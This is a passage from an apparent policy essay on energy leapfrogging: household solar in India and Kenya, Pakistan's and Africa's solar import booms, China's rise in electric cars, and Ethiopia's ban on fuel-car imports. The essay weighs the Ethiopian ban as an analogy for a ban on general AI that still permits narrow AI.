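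By the second visit, the newly connected households were using only 10.8 kilowatt-hours a month, or 360 watt-hours a day, which two of the 50-watt panels in the earlier example could supply. Solar could have provided about as much electricity as these families used in those years, without the poles and wires. But the grid would let them use more later if they could afford the appliances. Households connected before the study began used about 70 kilowatt-hours a month, and the average in Nairobi was 190.

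Some of the low demand may reflect a lack of cash. In a survey before the offers, 58 per cent of households said they would pay $171 for a connection, but only 27 per cent said they would if the money was due within six weeks. That is close to the 24 per cent who paid in the experiment. Long waits for a connection, which averaged seven months, and unreliable supply may also have reduced demand. But even if connections were worth as much to households as they said they would pay without a deadline, the benefits would probably not have covered the cost.

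These results are fairly typical. J-PAL's *Expanding household electricity access*, a review of the research, reports that recent trials found minimal effects on household welfare from either the grid or off-grid solar. Four of the seven studies that measured income found no effect. The review also notes that no country has become rich without using a lot of energy. These findings are compatible because connecting a poor family's home is very different from powering a factory where its members might find work. Burgess and colleagues note that studies of electrification across whole regions tend to find bigger economic benefits than studies of individual households.

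The grid was worth far more than solar to households in Bihar, but the total surplus from all their electricity in 2017 was only 1,169 rupees a year, or about $20. They preferred the grid because it could run a fan or a television and cost them little. The two solar trials and the Kenyan grid trial give little reason to think that a household connection alone would have lifted them out of poverty.

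### A bridge to the grid

In his memo for the Energy for Growth Hub, Thurber calls household solar only a partial success because it lacks functional equivalence. A home system with a battery still can't match the grid, or even a diesel generator, in letting people use as much power as they want at any time. Household solar does meet his other two criteria for a successful leapfrog, since rich countries had already proved the technology and it spared people the wait for expensive power lines. He suggests that mini-grids, few of which have covered their costs, may be better understood as a workaround for remote places until they can become part of a larger grid.

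Burgess and colleagues reach a similar view and call off-grid solar "a bridge to the grid". In their projections for Bihar, halving the price of solar gives electricity to another 18 per cent of households but raises total surplus by only 17 per cent, because the new users are mostly poor and value it little. With a reliable grid in every village, 87 per cent of households choose the grid and 9 per cent choose solar. If development also raises the poorer half of households to today's median income, solar's share falls to about 1 per cent.

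Household solar and microgrids can still be well worth having at first. Millions of families in Bangladesh had electric light years before the grid could have reached them, and people in Bihar could stop using a microgrid at the end of any month. But these limited substitutes can lose most of their users once fuller service is available and affordable. The danger is treating a few lamps as a permanent answer and neglecting to build anything better.

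Solar now powers 30 to 60 per cent of rural homes in parts of Africa. Burgess and colleagues applied their model to eight African countries and attributed the difference from Bihar to supply, because the grid there reaches fewer places and costs more. They projected that most African households would also choose the grid if they had Bihar's at Bihar's subsidised prices. The projection assumes that off-grid solar can power no more than it did in Bihar in the 2010s, so much larger home systems could change the result if they became cheap enough.

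## The solar import boom in Pakistan and Africa

Millions of people can now afford much larger home solar systems than those in Bihar. In Pakistan, the average household with solar has 2.4 kilowatts of panels, 48 times the capacity of the 50-watt panel in the earlier example. Households, farmers and businesses bought most of Pakistan's panels with their own money, because solar was cheaper than grid electricity. This makes Pakistan the strongest recent case for an energy leapfrog. A similar boom has begun in parts of Africa.

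### Why panels became cheap

Rich countries paid for much of the early fall in prices. In 2000, Germany began guaranteeing owners of solar panels a price well above the market rate for their electricity for 20 years, and other electricity customers covered the cost. Japan, Spain, Italy and several American states also subsidised solar. These subsidies created demand for a technology that couldn't yet compete, and manufacturers found cheaper ways to make panels as they made more of them. Chinese companies, with support from their government, then built the enormous factories that now supply most of the world.

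Solar panels cost roughly $2 per watt in 2010 and 20 cents in 2020. In 2024, the average wholesale price fell by nearly 45 per cent to 9 cents, according to International Energy Agency (IEA) figures in GlobalMarkets' *Developing nations achieve massive solar power growth*. At that price, the panels for an average Pakistani household with solar would cost about $216, before shipping, installation and other equipment.

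The 2024 price was partly the result of a glut. Goldman Sachs estimated that Chinese factories could make twice as many panels as the world wanted that year. According to the Payne Institute's *Africa's Solar Inflection Point*, more than 40 smaller solar firms delisted, went bankrupt or sold themselves to competitors between 2024 and early 2025. Investors in these firms therefore also paid for some of the cheap panels. Panels may not stay this cheap, because the Chinese government has since ordered cuts in output and the price of polysilicon, the main raw material, rose 48 per cent in September 2025.

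Making them also takes a lot of electricity, much of it from coal. The IEA estimated in 2022 that coal supplied about 62 per cent of the electricity that panel manufacturers used worldwide. A panel typically makes up for the emissions from its manufacture within its first year, so importing it still helps the climate. But a country that skips coal by importing panels relies on coal plants and subsidies in other countries. Rahul Tongia, of the New Delhi think tank CSEP, thinks rich countries should keep buying new technologies early because this lowers the cost for poorer ones. "So let them pay the premium," he says in DW's *Can developing countries leapfrog fossil fuels?* (2026).

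### Who bought the panels in Pakistan

Pakistan imported 2.5 gigawatts (GW) of Chinese solar panels in 2021, according to Breakthrough Energy's *Chinese solar panel imports to Pakistan are soaring this year* (2025). A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor, but solar panels reach their rated output only in full sun. Imports rose to 3.3 GW in 2022 and 17 GW in 2024, which was double the 2023 figure, according to a government report described in Geo News' *Pakistan becomes world's third-largest importer of solar panels* (2026).

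By March 2026, Pakistan had imported a total of 54 GW of solar panels, compared with 41 GW of capacity at all the power stations on its public grid (Naveed and Imran, *Pakistan Electricity Review*, 2026). But only 7 GW of the panels arrived in the last nine months, after 18 GW in the twelve months before. Business Recorder's *Solar adoption* reports that monthly spending on imported panels fell to its lowest in about four years in December 2025. The government had ended a long-standing tax exemption for panels in mid-2025, which may have contributed to the slowdown.

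Pakistanis bought solar panels mainly to save money, as electricity bills had risen 155 per cent since 2021. *The solarisation of Pakistan's energy economy* (Jones, Imran and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of home solar with a medium-sized battery at around 20 rupees (7 US cents) per kilowatt-hour, against 40 rupees for grid electricity and 120 for a diesel generator. The grid was also unreliable. The researchers work for Ember and Renewables First, two think tanks that favour clean energy, but much of their evidence comes from official statistics and customs records.

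Households own 44 per cent of this small-scale solar capacity, industry 26 per cent, farms 21 per cent, and shops and offices 9 per cent. About 7 million of Pakistan's 40 million households have panels. Nearly three-quarters of these households are in the countryside, where the grid is worst, and most are relatively well off, because buyers have to pay upfront. Some poorer people have made large sacrifices to buy panels. At the United Nations climate conference in November 2026, Pakistan's climate minister described a villager who had sold 12 buffaloes and cows to do so, according to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan seeks financing for household solar revolution* (2026).

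Farmers switched to solar fastest. In 2022, diesel powered 79 per cent of Pakistan's tubewells (pumped irrigation wells) and solar powered almost none. By 2025, solar powered 61 per cent and diesel 28 per cent. Jones and colleagues calculate that the switch saves 1.9 billion litres of diesel a year. But farmers also drilled more wells and now have little reason to limit pumping on sunny days, which threatens to deplete the groundwater.

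### Less from the grid, more electricity overall

Jones and colleagues estimate that small-scale solar produced 51 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) in the year to June 2025, up from 15 TWh two years earlier. Grid generation fell by 3 per cent over those two years, but total electricity use rose by 21 per cent, while the economy grew by 5.2 per cent. Households used 32 per cent more electricity but took only 6 per cent more from the grid. Many bought panels partly so that they could afford to run an air conditioner, which uses far more power than the two lamps and phone charger supplied by an Indian microgrid.

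These estimates are probably too high. Most of the panels are unmetered, so the researchers worked from an estimate of 38 GW installed by June 2025. Their figure of 51 TWh is about what 38 GW would produce in a full year, but about 17 GW was installed during that year. Counting the new panels for half the year gives closer to 39 TWh, and doing the same for the earlier year cuts the growth in total electricity use to about 15 per cent. The 38 GW is also uncertain, since a satellite study put the total at 27.5 GW and a survey of 5,300 households and businesses put it at 33 GW. Even the lower figures would mean a very fast change.

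The effect on Pakistan's grid is easier to measure. Grid sales fell from 125 TWh in 2021–22 to 111 TWh in 2024–25, even as the number of customers grew. Around Lahore, grid demand in the sunniest hours dropped from about 2.2 GW in 2024 to 0.765 GW in 2026, according to pv magazine (2026). Demand there now rises by more than 1.1 GW over four hours as the sun sets.

### How much imported gas did solar save?

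*The hedge that paid off* (Harrison, 2026) estimates that solar had saved Pakistan more than $12 billion in oil and gas imports by February 2026. The estimate assumes that solar in cities and from large plants replaced liquefied natural gas (LNG), which Pakistan imports by ship, and that rural off-grid solar replaced diesel.

This assumption is hard to reconcile with the surge in electricity use. If most of the solar power went to people who could not have afforded as much power from the grid, as Jones and colleagues argue, then much of it did not replace other energy. The $12 billion is closer to the cost of supplying the same energy with imported fuel than to what Pakistan would have spent without solar.

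Some of the saving is real. Pakistan has diverted unneeded LNG shipments to other buyers, and its LNG-fired generation fell from 30.8 TWh in 2023–24 to 28.7 TWh the next year. But coal-fired generation rose by 19.5 per cent that same year to 24.5 TWh, more than making up for the drop. Harrison also reports that oil and gas imports fell by 40 per cent between 2022 and 2024, but Pakistan was in a severe economic crisis at the time, so solar can't account for the whole fall.

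When war closed the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, cutting off the sea route for much of Pakistan's oil and LNG, solar largely met the country's electricity demand during the day. In March, Harrison wrote that the government wasn't considering power cuts, but it later had to bring them back in the evenings. Analysts at S&P Global still expect Pakistan's demand for LNG to grow to 2050 as its own gas fields run down.

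### Who pays for the old grid

Pakistan's power stations have contracts that pay them for being available, whether or not anyone needs their electricity. Grid customers cover these capacity payments through the price of each unit they buy. When people with solar buy fewer units, everyone else pays more per unit.

The capacity charge rose from 10.11 to 14.21 rupees per kilowatt-hour between 2022–23 and 2024–25. Solar probably explains only a small part of this increase. According to Naveed and Imran, total capacity payments rose by 38 per cent, mainly because of new gas, coal and hydroelectric plants and their debts, while the output over which the grid spread this cost fell by less than 2 per cent. Solar's share of the increase would be larger if people with solar panels would otherwise have bought much more electricity from the grid.

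IEEFA's *Net Metering Reforms and Grid Challenges Amid Pakistan's Solar Rise* (2025) cites a government estimate that falling sales in 2023–24 added 0.9 rupees to the price of a unit of electricity, and that this could reach 3.6 rupees by 2034. A study reported in The News put the increase at 2 rupees. On a price of about 40 rupees, an increase of 0.9 to 2 rupees is between 2 and 5 per cent. That is not yet ruinous, but it falls on customers without panels, who are poorer on average.

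In February 2026, the regulator responded by replacing net metering with net billing. Net metering let solar owners cancel out each unit of power they took from the grid with a unit they sent. Under net billing, the utility pays them less for each unit than it charges them. Dawn's *Nepra pulls the plug on net-metering* (2026) reports that new solar customers will receive 10 to 11 rupees a unit, down from 26, and pay 37 to 55 rupees a unit for grid power.

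A household that sends 300 units to the grid by day and takes 300 back at night pays for no units under net metering. Under net billing, at 40 rupees a unit, it owes 12,000 rupees for the units it takes and earns about 3,000 for those it sends, leaving a bill of about 9,000 rupees ($32).

The regulator initially moved existing customers to net billing too, although officials had promised to honour their seven-year contracts. NEPRA's subsequent draft *Amendment in National Electric Power Regulatory Authority (Prosumer) Regulations, 2026* (2026) would let them keep the old terms until their contracts expired. In August, Lahore's utility began correcting the bills of thousands of customers with valid contracts, according to Daily Pakistan's *Relief for Solar consumers as LESCO starts reversing Net Billing Errors* (2026). On 5 December, the same outlet's *Blow to Electricity Consumers as LESCO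 moves Solar Users From Net Metering* (2026) reported that the utility was moving solar users to net billing.

Net billing is unlikely to fix the grid's finances. It would save the utilities nearly 31 billion rupees a year, according to research summarised by the news agency INP, while excess electricity losses on their networks cost 265 billion in 2024–25. It also applies only to registered systems, which totalled 8.3 GW at the end of 2025. Most owners never sell power to the grid, and Jones and colleagues expect that those who do will buy batteries rather than return as full customers. In June 2026, the government was also considering raising the sales tax on panels from 10 to 18 per cent, ProPakistani (2026) reported.

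### Africa's uncounted panels

Africa's boom is smaller and harder to measure. In its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026, the IEA reports that Africa imported about 26 GW of solar equipment in 2025, while governments and companies reported installing only about 10 GW. allAfrica's *Africa's Solar Boom Shifts From Mega-Projects to Small-Scale Systems* (2026) puts the gap over five years at about 35 GW. Some of the equipment is probably still in warehouses, and about 15 per cent of the imports are cells that factories have yet to turn into panels. But satellite images show a significant share of the uncounted panels already in use.

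Ember tried to correct the official figures by tracking Chinese exports to each country. *Africa's solar boom is bigger than official statistics reveal* (Paul, 2026) reports that Ember estimated Africa added 12 GW in 2025, compared with an earlier IEA figure of 6.2 GW and 4.6 GW from the International Renewable Energy Agency. Ember expects Africa to add 17 GW in 2026, 45 per cent more than in 2025. About three-quarters of the capacity added between 2023 and 2025 was small-scale, and owners often have no reason to register it.

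Ember converts exports into installations with a rate based on the European Union and five other markets, where people install about 73 per cent of panels within six months, according to PV Tech's *Africa's hidden solar boom revealed* (2026). African importers may take longer to sell their stock, which would make Ember's estimates too high. The estimates should still be more accurate than the official figures, since only 14 of Africa's 54 countries had reported any data for 2025.

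Semafor's *Africa's Solar Installations Set for Record Growth in 2026* (2026) notes that nearly 600 million Africans still have no electricity. If all 17 GW went to them, each person would get about 28 watts, a little over half a small panel. Much of it will go to other people. South Africa, which has an extensive grid, accounts for more than a third of recent additions. In Nigeria, many buyers already have a grid connection or a generator and want something cheaper and more reliable. The import figures are in watts, so they don't show how many homes got electricity for the first time.

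Cheap panels also do not remove other obstacles. Energy specialists in ABC News' *Focus turns to building stronger institutions in Africa* (2026) blame slow permits, poor grid planning, weak regulation and a lack of finance for delaying larger projects.

### Nights, batteries and factories

Solar panels produce nothing after dark, when many households use the most electricity. Batteries can fill this gap, and their price fell from $460 per kilowatt-hour of storage in 2015 to about $110 in 2024, according to TaiyangNews' *Pakistan BESS Imports Surge 220% To 4.6 GWh In 2025*. Jones and colleagues put the cost of storing electricity in 2025 at $65 per megawatt-hour, or 6.5 cents per kilowatt-hour delivered. In Africa, solar power with enough storage to run day and night now costs $76 per megawatt-hour, according to a 2026 industry report covered in Tech Labari's *New Data Positions Africa as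 the World's Fastest-Growing Solar Market*. That is cheaper than power from new fossil-fuel plants in many African countries.

These averages don't show the large upfront cost of batteries. Running a one-kilowatt air conditioner for five hours in the evening takes 5 kilowatt-hours of storage, or $550 of batteries at the 2024 price. That is about two and a half times the wholesale price of an average Pakistani household's panels. Poorer families may be able to afford daytime power but not the batteries to run an air conditioner in the evening.

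Pakistan and African countries are also importing batteries. African countries spent $2.6 billion on Chinese battery systems in 2025, more than the $2 billion they spent on Chinese panels, according to Zawya. Pakistan imported 4.6 gigawatt-hours of storage that year, bringing its total imports to 7.6 gigawatt-hours. Together, Pakistan's batteries could hold only 5 to 7 per cent of what the country's small-scale solar produces on an average day. Most Pakistanis with solar still depend on the grid at night. At the November climate conference, Pakistan's climate minister said that panels alone were not enough and asked for foreign money for storage and grid connections.

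Industry is harder to run on solar. Solar can supply most of the power for an office or a light factory, and it could provide the low-temperature heat that textile and food companies now get from gas. But cement kilns need very high temperatures and still burn conventional fuels. Large factories also need more power than rooftop panels can supply, so they need big solar farms and power lines to connect to them.

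Pakistan's boom therefore comes closer to functional equivalence, the one of Thurber's three marks that small household systems lacked. Solar panels give their owners cheaper and more reliable power than the grid by day, but they can't replace the grid at night unless the owners can afford enough batteries. The boom has not spared Pakistan much new infrastructure so far, because the country had already built its power stations.

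### Adding to fossil fuels, replacing them or never needing them

Enthusiasts for solar often conflate three claims: that it adds to fossil power, that it replaces fossil power, and that it makes new fossil plants unnecessary. The data from Pakistan best support the first. People with solar mostly used more electricity, and the country's use of energy from other sources rose by 2 per cent over the same two years.

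Solar has replaced other energy sources in some places, most clearly where farmers swapped diesel pumps for solar ones. Factories also took 6 per cent less electricity from the grid between 2022–23 and 2024–25. But their gas use was already falling because of higher prices, and in many cases solar made up for gas they had stopped using.

The claim about new fossil plants matters most for leapfrogging, but Pakistan isn't a good test of it. Jones and colleagues point out that Pakistanis installed 27 GW of small-scale solar in two years, as much capacity as all the country's working coal, gas and oil plants. But panels produce far less than their rated output on average, so under 6 GW of fossil plants running 80 per cent of the time could generate the same amount of electricity. Pakistan already had idle plants, using only 43 per cent of its thermal capacity in 2024–25, and those plants now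 help to supply electricity after dark. Some farmers did leapfrog in the full sense. The number of tubewells grew by 240,000 between 2022 and 2025, and many of the new ones probably never had a diesel pump.

Mozambique is a better test because it still has a choice. It has large gas fields off its northern coast, plenty of hydropower and huge unused potential for solar and wind. Philipp Trotter, who studies sustainability at the University of Wuppertal, told DW that such countries "could still go in different directions". He accepts the moral case for letting the poorest countries use fossil fuels, but doubts that new gas would be profitable, because the projects take years to build and by then Mozambique may be competing in a shrinking market. He also says gas could work out, and there is little research on which path would be more profitable.

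Solar could supply much of the electricity that Mozambicans need, but it can't easily replace the revenue the government hopes to earn from gas exports. Solar also needs more money upfront. Kenya gets almost 90 per cent of its electricity from renewable sources, but only after its government spent decades developing geothermal power, using public money and development-bank loans to cover the riskiest early stages. Mozambique is deep in debt and has a worse credit rating, so it would struggle to borrow on similar terms.

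## Cleaner cars in China and Ethiopia

Pakistanis bought solar panels to save money, with little direction from their government. The governments of China and Ethiopia, by contrast, tried to bring about a leap to electric cars. China's leaders wanted their carmakers to overtake foreign companies by going electric. Ethiopia's government banned imports of petrol and diesel cars in 2024 but let people buy electric ones. None of the earlier cases involved a ban on the older technology, so Ethiopia is the closest parallel in energy to banning general AI while permitting narrow AI.

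### Why joint ventures brought China little clean technology

The Chinese government has promoted car-making since the 1950s, and in 1994 it named cars a "pillar industry". Chinese companies couldn't yet make advanced cars on their own, so they worked with foreign carmakers through licences and joint ventures (companies co-owned by a Chinese and a foreign firm). This looked like a good opportunity to leapfrog, because the foreign partners had better technology and most Chinese people did not own a car yet.

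In *Limits to Leapfrogging in Energy Technologies?*, Kelly Sims Gallagher (2006) examined the three main passenger-car ventures between Chinese and American firms. The American firms brought technology to China, but until the late 1990s it led to little leapfrogging in energy use or pollution. Gallagher concluded that China needed more technological capability of its own and stricter energy and environmental rules, and that foreign firms also had a responsibility to help.

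Capability matters because a company that can't make an advanced engine depends on what its partner chooses to share. *China's leapfrogging in electromobility* (Altenburg, Corrocher and Malerba, 2022) reports that foreign carmakers were reluctant to use their best technology in joint ventures because they feared losing their core know-how. Strict rules against selling dirty cars could have forced the ventures to bring in cleaner technology. Customers were unlikely to demand it because cleaner exhaust, unlike a mobile phone, mostly benefits people other than the buyer.

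Three case studies can't show how much each of these obstacles mattered. Gallagher's point about capability applies mainly to countries that want to make the new technology themselves. A farmer in Pakistan can run a pump on a Chinese solar panel even if no Pakistani company knows how to make the panels.

### How China came to lead in electric cars

Around 2009, the Chinese government committed to electric vehicles. Foreign companies had spent decades perfecting petrol engines, but an electric drivetrain has far fewer parts, and its most valuable component is the battery. Chinese companies already made lithium batteries for computers and other electronics. Switching to electric vehicles would therefore let them make better use of their battery experience and make much of their rivals' engine experience less valuable.

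At first, the plan went badly. The government had aimed to produce 500,000 electric vehicles by 2011, but Howell, Lee and Heal (2015) reported in *Leapfrogging or Stalling Out?* that China had only about 40,000 on the road in mid-2013. More than 80 per cent of them were buses, taxis and other public vehicles. In 2012, Americans bought about 30 times as many hybrid and electric cars as the Chinese did. Batteries were expensive everywhere, but the paper also blamed weak Chinese carmakers and trade barriers, both at China's borders and between its cities and provinces. Joint ventures were still mostly failing to transfer technology. The paper recommended letting foreign electric-car technology into China more freely and paying more attention to small, cheap vehicles.

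China's government was already spending heavily on electric vehicles, and it continued to do so. In some cities, central and local subsidies together could reach 120,000 yuan ($19,600) per vehicle. Many local governments gave electric cars free number plates, while buyers of petrol cars had to enter a lottery or an auction for theirs. Cities bought electric buses and taxis, and the state paid for battery research. From 2016, the government gradually cut the subsidies and tied them more closely to performance. In 2018, it began requiring carmakers to meet targets for electric vehicles.

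Chinese companies also found ways to acquire skills without waiting for joint-venture partners to share them. Geely bought Volvo, and BYD, now China's largest seller of electric cars, hired leading designers from Audi, Ferrari and Mercedes-Benz.

The number of electric passenger cars in China rose from 300,000 in 2015 to 4.5 million in 2020, close to the government's target of 5 million electric vehicles by then. But Altenburg and colleagues found that sales relied heavily on government incentives and stagnated when purchase subsidies were halved. China exported almost none of the cars. They judged that China was leapfrogging in electric buses and batteries but still catching up in passenger cars.

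Chinese carmakers have since become major exporters. China exported 4.61 million "new energy vehicles" in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 2.615 million in all of 2025, according to Xinhua's *NEVs gain further ground in China's auto market* (2026). The category covers battery-electric, plug-in hybrid and fuel-cell vehicles. These vehicles made up 54.8 per cent of all vehicle sales in those ten months, including exports. Foreign carmakers now want Chinese technology too. Volkswagen, for example, has developed a car with the Chinese start-up XPeng, according to Global Times' *China's NEV retail sales pass 1 million in October* (2026).

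The home market is weaker than these figures suggest. In October 2026, new energy vehicles reached a record 67.5 per cent of retail car sales, even though their sales fell by 14 per cent from a year earlier. Their share rose because petrol-car sales fell further, by 45 per cent, as Yicai Global's *China’s Car Sales Fall for 13th Straight Month in October* (2026) reports.

China did not skip petrol cars. By 2011, it already made and sold more cars than any other country, and nearly all of them ran on petrol or diesel. In the first ten months of 2026, 4.66 million of the 9.27 million vehicles it exported were still conventional, according to figures in Global Times' *China's NEV exports hit 606,000 units in October, up 140% year-on-year* (2026). The rest were new energy vehicles, which include plug-in hybrids that also have petrol engines. China's success is therefore mainly leapfrogging in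 the economists' sense of overtaking the leaders.

The petrol-car industry probably helped by giving China factories, suppliers and a huge home market, but experience with petrol cars wasn't enough. In October 2026, new energy vehicles made up 84.8 per cent of Chinese brands' retail sales but only 19.7 per cent of the main joint-venture brands' retail sales, even though the joint ventures had access to foreign carmakers' experience.

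Some Chinese families may have leapfrogged petrol cars, even though the country as a whole did not. China had only 44 passenger cars per 1,000 people in the early 2010s, compared with 423 in the United States, so many people buying an electric car there today may never have owned a petrol one. Much of the electricity for these cars still comes from coal, and Howell and colleagues warned that pollution from coal plants could cancel out the benefit of cleaner exhausts.

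### What Ethiopia banned

In January 2024, Ethiopia's transport minister, Alemu Sime, told a parliamentary committee that the government would strictly enforce a ban on importing fuel-burning vehicles for personal use, Addis Fortune (2024) reported. Ethiopia was the first country to introduce such a ban. It makes few cars, so the policy came close to a ban on selling new petrol cars, though people could keep the petrol cars they already owned.

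The ban seems to rest on ministerial orders rather than an act of parliament, and its scope was unclear for months. In July 2024, tractors and refrigerated trucks were stuck at port in Djibouti, and the head of the Ethiopian Investment Commission complained that there were "no directions over which vehicles have been banned" (Italo, 2024). The Finance Ministry issued a directive the following month. Sahlu (2024) reported in *Gov't ban on vehicle imports stokes uncertainty among diplomatic community* that the Foreign Ministry told embassies and international organisations they were covered too, and that some diplomats argued this breached the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations.

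Addis Insight's *Ministry of Finance Greenlights Entry of Fuel Vehicles Stuck at Djibouti* (2024) reports that the ban covers tariff heading 87.03, the customs category for passenger cars. In October 2024, the ministry set terms for admitting some stranded cars bought before early 2024. Ambulances, military vehicles and heavy machinery are exempt, according to Down To Earth's *E-powering Ethiopia and its integrated leap to zero-emission mobility*.

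In 2025, the government widened the ban to include kits for assembling petrol cars in Ethiopia, CleanTechnica (2025) reported. Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed then extended it to fuel-powered trucks, according to APA News. He announced this at the launch of a refinery project, where he also said that about 2,000 buses would switch to gas. Ethiopia is trying to use less imported oil but isn't trying to give up fossil fuels altogether.

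### Saving dollars and using hydropower

Ethiopia's main reason for the ban was a shortage of foreign currency. In 2022, the central bank had already told banks to stop arranging payment for 38 kinds of imports, including some motor vehicles (International Chamber of Commerce, 2022). Ethiopia defaulted on its foreign bonds in 2023 and received a $3.4 billion bailout from the International Monetary Fund the next year.

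Fuel was one of Ethiopia's largest imports. It cost about $4 billion in 2023, according to *Ethiopia launches National E-Mobility Strategy 2025–2030* (2026) by UNECA, the United Nations' economic commission for Africa. Addis Fortune reports a cost of $2.5 billion for 2024, still equal to 32 per cent of the country's export earnings. The government had also spent billions over the past decade subsidising petrol.

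Ethiopia makes its own electricity, almost all from hydropower. The Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam, completed in 2025 at a cost of $5 billion, has a capacity of 5,150 megawatts. The Star's *EV sales boom in Ethiopia* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says the country has more generating capacity than it needs and sells power to its neighbours. Bareo Hassen Bareo, the state minister for transport, told Bloomberg that the switch to electric vehicles was about "our energy sovereignty", because Ethiopia can set the price of its electricity but not of oil.

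*Ethiopia goes electric following gas car ban* (Kuebler and Wegayehu, 2026) reports that about half of Ethiopians still have no electricity at home. The surplus power can't reach them without more power lines, but in the meantime it can charge cars in the cities. The policy therefore makes sense for the national budget, but it does little directly for the poorest Ethiopians, who have neither a car nor electricity at home.

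In *Ambizioni elettriche*, the German journalist Paul Munzinger describes leapfrogging as using Ethiopia's backwardness to skip a fossil-fuel era that never really began there (Munzinger, 2026). Gerschenkron made a similar argument about nineteenth-century industry. Ethiopia has 13 vehicles per 1,000 people, against an African average of 73, so it has far fewer petrol cars to replace than most countries.

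Taxes favour electric cars even without the ban. Customs duty is 15 per cent on a fully assembled electric car, 5 per cent on a partly assembled one and zero on a kit for local assembly. The US International Trade Administration's *Ethiopia Automotive EV Market* lists four taxes on imported petrol cars: 15 per cent value added tax, up to 100 per cent excise, a 10 per cent surtax and 3 per cent withholding tax. The simple sum of these is 128 per cent at the highest excise rate, which would be $12,800 on a $10,000 car, compared with $1,500 for a fully assembled electric one. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the growth in electric cars came from the ban.

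### How many electric vehicles Ethiopia has

UNECA reports that Ethiopia had 7,000 electric vehicles in 2023 and projects 115,000 by the end of 2026. In June 2026, Kuebler and Wegayehu put the number at more than 100,000. According to government figures, electric vehicles rose from under 1 per cent to nearly 6 per cent of all vehicles on the road within two years of the ban. The government wants 500,000 by 2030.

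These totals may be too high. *Chinese EVs power Africa's green transition amid fuel crunch* (2026), a Xinhua report, says that about 25,000 electric vehicles were sold in Africa in 2025, up from about 4,000 in 2023. Even if sales in 2024 had matched those in 2025, the three-year total for the whole continent would be only about 54,000. Ethiopia's count may include electric motorcycles and three-wheelers, or Xinhua's figures may miss many imports. Addis Fortune reported in November 2025 that Ethiopia had already reached 115,000, the number UNECA projects for a year later. The US Commerce Department page gives only "more than 30,000", though its figure may be older. Electric vehicles have clearly become much more common, but nobody seems to have published a reliable count.

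They are also concentrated in the capital, Addis Ababa. Munzinger visited Bahir Dar, a city of about 500,000 people, and met a driver who said the city had 40 electric cars. The driver was confident of the number because two rich families had hired all of them for a wedding.

### Prices and running costs

In early 2026, a new BYD Seagull hatchback cost 3.6 million birr ($23,000) in Addis Ababa, according to The Star. Before the ban, a second-hand Suzuki saloon cost more than 4.2 million. But the driver in Bahir Dar paid 4.6 million birr for his BYD, considerably more than he would have spent on a petrol car, and Addis Fortune reports that used petrol cars are still more affordable and far more popular. Average income is below $100 a month, so even the Seagull costs more than 19 years' income.

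The savings depend on how much people drive. A taxi driver told Kuebler and Wegayehu that he used to spend 40,000 to 50,000 birr a month on petrol and now spends at most 5,000 on electricity. At that rate, he would save the price of a Seagull in about seven to nine years. The transport ministry estimates that an average owner's monthly bill falls from $27 to $4, a saving of only $276 a year. Saving the price of the car would then take more than 80 years, though a petrol car would also cost money. Public transport gains much more. At one bus depot in Addis Ababa, fuel for 30 diesel buses costs over 11 million birr a month, while electricity for 30 electric buses costs about 1.5 million.

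Electric cars became more attractive when war disrupted oil shipments in 2026. Queues for fuel in Addis Ababa lasted more than a day, and drivers who could charge at home avoided them. The ban was two years old by then, so some Ethiopians already had electric cars that they might not have chosen otherwise.

### Charging and repairs

Ethiopia had about 46 charging stations in July 2024, according to Italo. By June 2026, it had around 500, mostly in the capital. IEA's *Ethiopia E-Mobility Strategy and Implementation Plan* sets out the national target of 2,230 stations by 2030, including one every 50 kilometres along highways. Capital Newspaper's *Ethiopia to electrify strategic Djibouti Trade Corridor with Multi-Million-Dollar EV Infrastructure Plan* (2026) reports that the government also plans to add charging on the road to Djibouti, Ethiopia's main trade route.

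Many people charge their cars at home, but the wiring can't always handle the load. One owner told Addis Fortune that he couldn't even use a light bulb while his car was charging, so he queued for nearly an hour at a public station instead. He kept his old petrol Toyota for long journeys. The station had frequent power cuts, and its operator kept a diesel generator for emergencies, such as ambulances with flat batteries.

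Repairs are another problem. In an Associated Press report in Fortune (2024), a civil servant who had bought an electric car complained that Chinese parts were expensive, few mechanics could fix it and its resale value was poor. Two years later, Down To Earth still listed a lack of service centres and trained staff among the main obstacles. The duty on a replacement battery is 60 per cent, and the battery sometimes costs half as much as the car. Most manufacturers promise that batteries will last eight to ten years, but Beshah (2026), an engineer at Addis Ababa University, points out that drivers may not be able to find or afford new ones. Most of Ethiopia's electric cars are too new to have needed a replacement, so their full cost is still unknown.

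These problems extend Gallagher's point about domestic capability. A country can use electric cars without knowing how to make them, but it needs electricians, mechanics and a dependable grid. Ethiopia is also trying to learn to make them. It has 17 plants that assemble electric vehicles from Chinese parts, and it wants to produce 30 per cent of its new electric vehicles locally by 2030. But assemblers told Addis Fortune that importing finished cars was more profitable. They said they paid 8 to 10 per cent duty on bare car bodies, which outweighed the 5 per cent tax advantage they were supposed to get. China spent decades building its industry behind trade barriers, and Ethiopia has neither the market nor the money to do the same.

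### How close Ethiopia is to a ban on general AI

Ethiopia did roughly what supporters of a ban on general AI propose. It banned a technology it considered harmful, allowed a safer one that does the same job and made the safer one cheaper. By Thurber's test, electric cars had already proved themselves abroad, and they are functionally equivalent to petrol cars for many people in Addis Ababa, who may even prefer them. But a substitute that works well for most buyers can still fail some of the people with the fewest alternatives. Electric cars are not equivalent for people whose work takes them far from a charger. One aid worker told Sahlu that electric vehicles could not deliver supplies to the rural areas that needed them most. Two flower and herb farms had to rent vehicles while their imports were held up.

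Ethiopia's government could respond to such problems because it had chosen the ban itself, and it decided which vehicles to exempt and when to widen the ban. It wanted to save foreign currency, and the country keeps whatever it saves. An international ban on general AI would mainly serve to reduce a danger to the whole world, and poorer countries might have little say in its terms.

Ethiopia could also reverse its policy if electric cars proved a mistake, because other countries still make petrol cars that its dealers could import. If the whole world stopped developing general AI, a country that regretted the decision would have nowhere to buy it. The country would also find it harder to know what it was missing, because nobody can yet measure what general AI would do for a poor country, whereas Ethiopians already know what petrol cars can do.

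Finally, Ethiopia's ban does not slow the development of electric cars. The price of battery packs fell by 88 per cent between 2010 and 2020, and Chinese companies are still competing to make better and cheaper cars for the whole world. Ethiopia benefits from this without paying for the research. Poorer countries could benefit from better narrow AI in the same way, but only if companies can keep improving it without the AI research that a ban would stop.

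## Whether growing economies now use less energy than rich ones did

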